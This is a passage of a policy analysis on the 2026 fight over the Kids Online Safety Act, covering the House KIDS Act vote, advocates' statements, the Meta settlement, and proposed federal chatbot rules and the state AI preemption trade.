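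Cantwell still objected, telling reporters that the preemption language would have prevented landmark social media cases in California. Blumenthal said preemption should not be in the bill at all. Pallone replied that its explicit purpose was to let states pass stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care." Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* reported the exchange. Pallone has the better argument, because the text that the House passed preserves product liability claims, among other claims. Companies could still argue in court that a particular state law obstructs the federal one, but they could try that even if the bill did not mention state law, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

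Guthrie brought the package to the floor on June 29 under a fast-track procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting. It passed 267 to 117, 11 votes more than it needed. Democrats were divided. Ted Lieu of California called it "a good first step," while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted no and said the attorneys general's warning had "weighed heavily" on her, according to Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026).

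It is uncertain how much of the change on state law came from parents. The Record reported that bereaved parents played a pivotal role in the committee's negotiations, and Fairplay said the consensus would have been impossible without ParentsSOS. But Guthrie also needed Democratic votes to reach two-thirds, and attorneys general from both parties had been objecting since February. Any of these pressures might have forced a change, and all were in the same direction.

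### The parents' statement of June 29

On the day of the vote, ten parents from seven families, including Maurine Molak and Todd and Mia Minor, issued a statement as members of ParentsSOS. They thanked Guthrie and Pallone for "meaningful improvements that our members have advocated for," listing default protections against compulsive use and contact from unknown adults, a ban on targeted advertising to minors, the federal floor, and the tougher knowledge standard. But they said they still strongly believed that Congress must enact a duty of care. They called the agreement "an important step" and said they wanted both chambers to pass the strongest possible protections that year.

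In their statement, the parents welcomed the deal without asking members to vote for it or calling it an acceptable final law. That left them free to support progress in the House and still campaign for the Senate bill. But the floor vote was yes or no, and praise from bereaved parents that day could only make it easier to vote yes. Three days earlier, Blumenthal and Cantwell had urged the House to reject the bill.

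Fairplay published the statement with its own introduction, *KIDS Act Statement* (2026). Fairplay said the members' position "should take precedence" because they knew the harm of failing to protect children and had worked hard to try to pass a law. It also repeated that it wanted KOSA to pass that year with a duty of care. Fairplay did not say whether it thought the House should pass the bill.

Fairplay had a good political reason to defer. Condemning the deal would have meant publicly contradicting parents it had spent years organizing, while endorsing it would have meant breaking with the bill's Senate sponsors. But losing a child does not settle whether a legal text will work, and Fairplay has policy staff who could have given an opinion on that. Fairplay also co-founded ParentsSOS, so it was not deferring to an outside body. The ten signatories spoke only for themselves. The network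 started with about 20 families, and founding members such as Joann Bogard did not sign, though that does not mean they disagreed.

Fairplay also overstated what the parents had won. It described a consensus that federal legislation "should not preempt state law in any way," but the KIDS Act would still override state laws that conflict with it.

The statement changed Fairplay's tone more than its goal. In October 2025, Golin had called the Senate bill "by far the best path forward," and Bogard had urged Congress to take its "rare second chance" to pass it. Parents at the May rally also asked for the Senate version. Five days before the House vote, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. The June deal addressed much of that concern but still lacked a duty of care. Other advocates were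 split. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of the KIDS Act on the day it passed, while Politico noted that the House passed it despite rebukes from child safety advocates.

Blackburn and Blumenthal criticized the bill without praising any part of it. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), released that day by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" and said removing the duty of care would maintain the status quo. The statement did not mention the federal floor or the knowledge standard. A week earlier, Blumenthal had called the revised bill "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). He feared that lobbyists would exploit confusion between two bills with the same name, and that Congress would pass the weaker one and consider the job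 done. The parents hoped that a House-passed bill would give the two chambers something to negotiate over.

### The Senate committee and the Meta settlement

Cruz kept his promise on August 5, when the Commerce Committee approved Senate KOSA by voice vote. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment on advertising mental health resources so that the bill could pass without additions. The sponsors used the occasion to attack the House again, and Blackburn said the Senate "cannot and will not" accept the House's version.

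Golin was more conciliatory. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), he called the Senate version the most protective of the bills under consideration and said the survivor parents had played the leading role in getting it that far. But he said the two chambers agreed "far more than they disagree" and asked their leaders to work together. He told The Record that the settlement of the preemption dispute "gives you hope that the duty of care can be worked out."

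The duty of care may be harder to compromise on than preemption. Lawmakers could let federal and state rules coexist, but a bill must either include the duty or omit it. They could narrow the duty further, perhaps by dropping some of the mental health harms, though neither side has publicly offered that. John Perrino, an Internet Society expert who has tracked KOSA for five years without taking a position on it, told The Record that all the friction had been over the duty and that "everyone's dug in."

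Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that Meta agreed to on August 26 with 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. If a federal court approves it, Meta would pay up to $18 billion and change how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram in those places. By default, teenagers could open only their messages and settings between midnight and 6 a.m. They would get no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and could spend no more than two hours a day across Meta's platforms, though supervising parents could change the settings.

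For a teenager using Instagram at two in the morning, the settlement's time limits would be firmer than any limit either bill spells out. Blackburn and Blumenthal argued that Congress still had to act because children need safeguards on every platform. Stefan Turkheimer of the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network praised the time limits but wanted legislation to set "a hard floor." The settlement's terms support the case for legislation, because a teenager could move to another app. Meta itself urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same standard, and about $5.3 billion of the settlement payment depends on what its competitors do.

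State attorneys general won the settlement's terms without KOSA, which also weakens the claim that nothing will change unless the bill passes. This gives Fairplay a strong reason to care about keeping state powers intact.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

With little time left before the midterm elections, supporters tried to pass Senate KOSA on September 30 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and Rand Paul objected. Much of Paul's speech, which Ibrahim (2026) quotes from the Congressional Record in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, repeats his July 2024 arguments against the bill. The Senate then left Washington until after the elections. No wider deal combining children's safety with limits on state AI laws had been reached either, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*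 (2026).

By December 5, 2026, news outlets had reported no later Senate vote on KOSA and no agreement with the House. Paul's objection blocked only passage by unanimous consent. The bill had at least 75 cosponsors in June, more than enough to end debate, so Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, could still schedule an ordinary vote. That would use floor time in a short session after the elections, and the House would still have to accept the duty of care or negotiate a substitute. If the two chambers don't pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both versions will lapse.

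## How did AI chatbots enter the campaign?

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote it mainly with social media in mind. By 2026 chatbots were part of the campaign, mostly because members of Congress had packaged chatbot rules with KOSA or considered them alongside it. KOSA itself would cover chatbots only in certain settings.

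### Would KOSA cover a chatbot?

Senate KOSA's list of covered services does not mention chatbots, so whether the bill covers them depends on its definitions. The Congressional Research Service gives the same list for the amended bill, but the detailed definitions below come from the 2025 text.

A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT would probably fall outside the bill. The U.S. Senate text defines an online platform as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content," but a chatbot mostly provides answers written by the company's own system. The closest fit is "messaging application," which the 2025 text does not define. The FTC could argue that typing to a chatbot is messaging. But the bill's exception for text messaging services refers to messages from a sender to a recipient, which suggests the drafters were thinking of people writing to each other.

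Companion apps, which offer a lasting character to talk to as a friend or partner, are harder to classify. An app where users mainly publish and share characters might count as a community forum. One built as a game might count as an online video game if it sells in-game items. One that offers only private conversation would be in the same position as ChatGPT.

The Kids Online Safety Act would most clearly apply to a chatbot inside a social network, because the network is already a covered platform. If the chatbot encouraged minors to use the network more, it would be a design feature, and the duty of care would apply to how the company built it.

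House KOSA is narrower and, under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), would not cover a stand-alone chatbot, because such a chatbot has no accounts for others to follow and does not exist mainly for sharing users' posts. The KIDS Act instead covers chatbots in a separate title, the SAFE BOTs Act, which has its own definitions.

| | Senate KOSA | House KOSA | SAFE BOTs Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
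| Stand-alone chatbot | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Companion app | Only if it is mainly a forum for users' content, or counts as a game or messaging app | Only if it is mainly for sharing users' content and meets the other tests | Yes |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Yes, if it encourages minors to use the network more | Yes, if it encourages minors to use the network more | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because SAFE BOTs exempts services whose chat function is "incidental" to their main purpose. A social network could claim that exemption for its built-in assistant, though this would be harder if the company also offered the assistant as a separate app.

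Even where KOSA applies, the House text does not require platforms to stop minors from "specifically requesting" content. Almost everything a chatbot writes responds to a request, so a company could try to use that wording to excuse much of what its chatbot tells minors.

### OpenAI's endorsement

OpenAI endorsed KOSA in May 2026, after Microsoft, Snap and X had done so. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), issued on May 13, Golin said the endorsement showed the bill's momentum but did nothing to change the "myriad threats" that OpenAI's own products posed to children. He also said the companies KOSA would directly affect were still spending millions of dollars on lobbying.

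Golin was right to treat OpenAI's support for the bill and the safety of its products as separate matters. If Senate KOSA doesn't cover ChatGPT, most of the cost of complying would fall on companies such as Meta and TikTok. OpenAI's endorsement could still be sincere, and the company would have obligations of its own if it ran a social network or if a court read "messaging application" broadly. But a company's support for a law that mainly binds other companies is weak evidence that its own chatbot is safe.

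### The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act

SAFE BOTs would apply when a provider knows or should have known that a user is under 17. For those users, the provider would have to:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI system at the start of the first interaction, and again whenever the user asks
- give contact details for a crisis hotline when the user raises suicide
- prevent the chatbot from falsely claiming to be a licensed professional
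- have reasonable policies for advising a break after three hours of continuous use
- have reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation and the promotion of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling to minors

These rules would take effect a year after enactment. They would have the same enforcers as the rest of the KIDS Act and, like the rest of the act, would set a minimum federal standard.

The companion AWARE Act would give the FTC a year to publish material for parents, teachers and minors on using chatbots safely, without imposing requirements on developers. Another provision would have the National Institutes of Health run a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health, including their effects on loneliness, social skills and suicidal thoughts. All of these measures passed the House as part of the KIDS Act but had not become law as of December 5,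 2026.

Fairplay describes dangers that go well beyond what these rules address. In Fairplay's *Statement* (2026), issued on June 4 about a different House bill, Golin said AI chatbots and platforms had already harmed children, and he listed suicide, sexual exploitation, and mental health harms from "compulsive use and unhealthy attachment." The short statement cites no cases or research, so it is better evidence of Fairplay's priorities than of how common these harms are.

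Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a companion character every evening, comes to depend on it, and one night mentions suicide. SAFE BOTs would require the app to give her a hotline number, but to suggest a break only if she talked for three hours without stopping. It would not require the company to change a character designed to make her feel guilty about leaving. The rule on sexual exploitation might not cover sexual role-play in text, because the KIDS Act defines exploitation by reference to existing federal crimes, such as enticement and child pornography.

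### The two Senate chatbot bills

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two stricter chatbot bills by voice vote at the same meeting as KOSA. Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act with Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California and Republican John Curtis of Utah. LaCasse gives its full name as the Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act.

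The bill relies heavily on parents. According to Cruz's summary, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents oversee a child's activity. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and their accounts would start with the most protective design settings. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and tell the parents of those on family accounts.

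This bill would do more for the 14-year-old in the example than SAFE BOTs, because the company would have to provide a hotline number and also try to control what the chatbot said about suicide. How much it helped her would depend largely on whether she had given her real age and whether her parents were paying attention. Notifying them could save her life, but it could also discourage a teenager who fears her parents from mentioning suicide at all.

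Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, restrict the use of their data to train AI models, and limit how long a chatbot could use their personal data to shape its replies. The bill as introduced told the FTC to set that limit. The committee replaced this with a default of 30 days, which parents could extend, Broadband Breakfast reported. Markey fought off an amendment to remove the cap, arguing that without it chatbots could build up an effectively permanent memory of minors. The cap may make companion chatbots less able to exploit a teenager's confidences, though it may also make them less useful to one who wants help with a long-term project.

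The Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than a dozen other groups supported Markey's bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed both chatbot bills, saying that parents should guide their children's online habits with the tools they already have and that the bills would replace parents' judgment with federal mandates. That objection is weaker against the CHATBOT Act, which is largely about giving parents more control. Both bills went to the full Senate and face the same January deadline as KOSA.

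Fairplay welcomed the two bills with reservations. Golin said they would add "deeply needed protections," and singled out the memory settings, the bans on advertising and on training AI with minors' data, and the prohibitions on features that cause compulsive use. But he said much work remained, and asked for "strong, baseline safety-by-design requirements." He did not specify those requirements, but the phrase usually means that companies must build a product to prevent foreseeable harm, instead of leaving families to find the right settings. For a companion app, that could mean testing whether a character encourages dependence and changing it before any child uses it. KOSA's duty of care takes the same approach, but KOSA mostly doesn't cover these products.

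### Blackburn's AI package

Blackburn had already proposed a duty of that kind in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a wide-ranging bill that would combine KOSA's provisions with new rules for AI. She published a summary of the bill in December 2025. It would require AI developers to take care in designing, developing and operating their systems to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers would also have to regularly assess how their algorithms, data practices and methods of keeping users engaged contributed to harm.

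She released a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction, on March 18, 2026. It would apply the duty of care to chatbot developers, ban minors from using AI companions and require chatbots to verify users' ages. It would also end Section 230, according to *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, a critique from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

This duty would be broader than the one in Senate KOSA. It would protect users of any age and, according to ITIF, cover "reasonably foreseeable" harms, while KOSA covers only the harms it lists. The 14-year-old in the example could not lawfully use her companion app, and the company running a general-purpose chatbot would owe her reasonable care. Every adult user would also have to go through an age check, which KOSA expressly does not require.

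ITIF argues that young people use AI companions to get help with schoolwork, practice social skills and find emotional support without being judged, and that the ban would remove these benefits without identifying which features do harm. This objection is stronger against the ban than against the duty of care, which would let a company keep the product and fix the dangerous parts.

### KOSA in exchange for state AI laws

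In June 2026, KOSA also became part of a negotiation over who should regulate AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House was negotiating with key senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, age verification rules and another Blackburn bill, the NO FAKES Act. That bill targets unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

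KOSA's supporters were drawn by the prospect of White House help with the House Republicans who had held up the duty of care. A speech in the Congressional Record for June 17 thanks the White House for signaling its support for the duty. Advocates of limiting state laws argue that developers need one set of rules. Blackburn said in December 2025 that a patchwork of state laws had hindered innovation. She presented federal protections as the alternative to "AI amnesty," meaning a block on state laws with nothing to replace them.

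ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in mid-June that states were increasingly regulating AI, even though the president had warned them not to six months earlier. A three-year block would therefore displace existing state laws as well as future ones, unless the package made exceptions.

Fairplay had given its view of such limits on June 4, in its statement on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted that bill, which would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Golin said the draft did not address several of the main harms to children and encouraged schools to use AI that nobody had proved safe or effective. He said any such law "cannot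 restrict states' ability to keep our children safe" from AI's fast-changing harms.

That statement was about the House draft, not an offer that included KOSA. But the White House package would fail the same test unless it exempted state laws protecting children. In August, Golin again said states should be able to keep passing and enforcing their own laws, and he listed this among the points on which both chambers agreed.

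Fairplay has good reason to be wary of the trade, because states would lose power over AI, including chatbots, while KOSA would mostly regulate social media. A child using a stand-alone chatbot could lose a state's protection and gain none from KOSA. Adding strong federal chatbot rules would make the trade fairer, but even those could be out of date within three years, and states would be unable to fill the gaps.

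ITIF also objects to combining KOSA with other proposals, though it wants less regulation than Fairplay does and thinks KOSA's duty of care is vague and may be unconstitutional. It says KOSA "is an online safety bill, not an AI bill," and that combining it with unrelated proposals gets in the way of proper debate. It likes some of KOSA's other provisions, such as parental controls and transparency about recommendations, and wants Congress to keep working on the bill separately.

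Separate bills would let members of Congress vote for child safety without also voting to limit state AI laws. But KOSA has twice failed to become law without such limits attached, and chatbots inside social networks will need consistent rules whichever bill contains them. Fairplay doesn't require complete separation, since it has supported chatbot bills alongside KOSA and its objection is to giving up state powers.

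By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might be slow. Lawmakers reached no deal before the November midterms. Smith (2026) then argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the election results would not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could lead to a federal standard.
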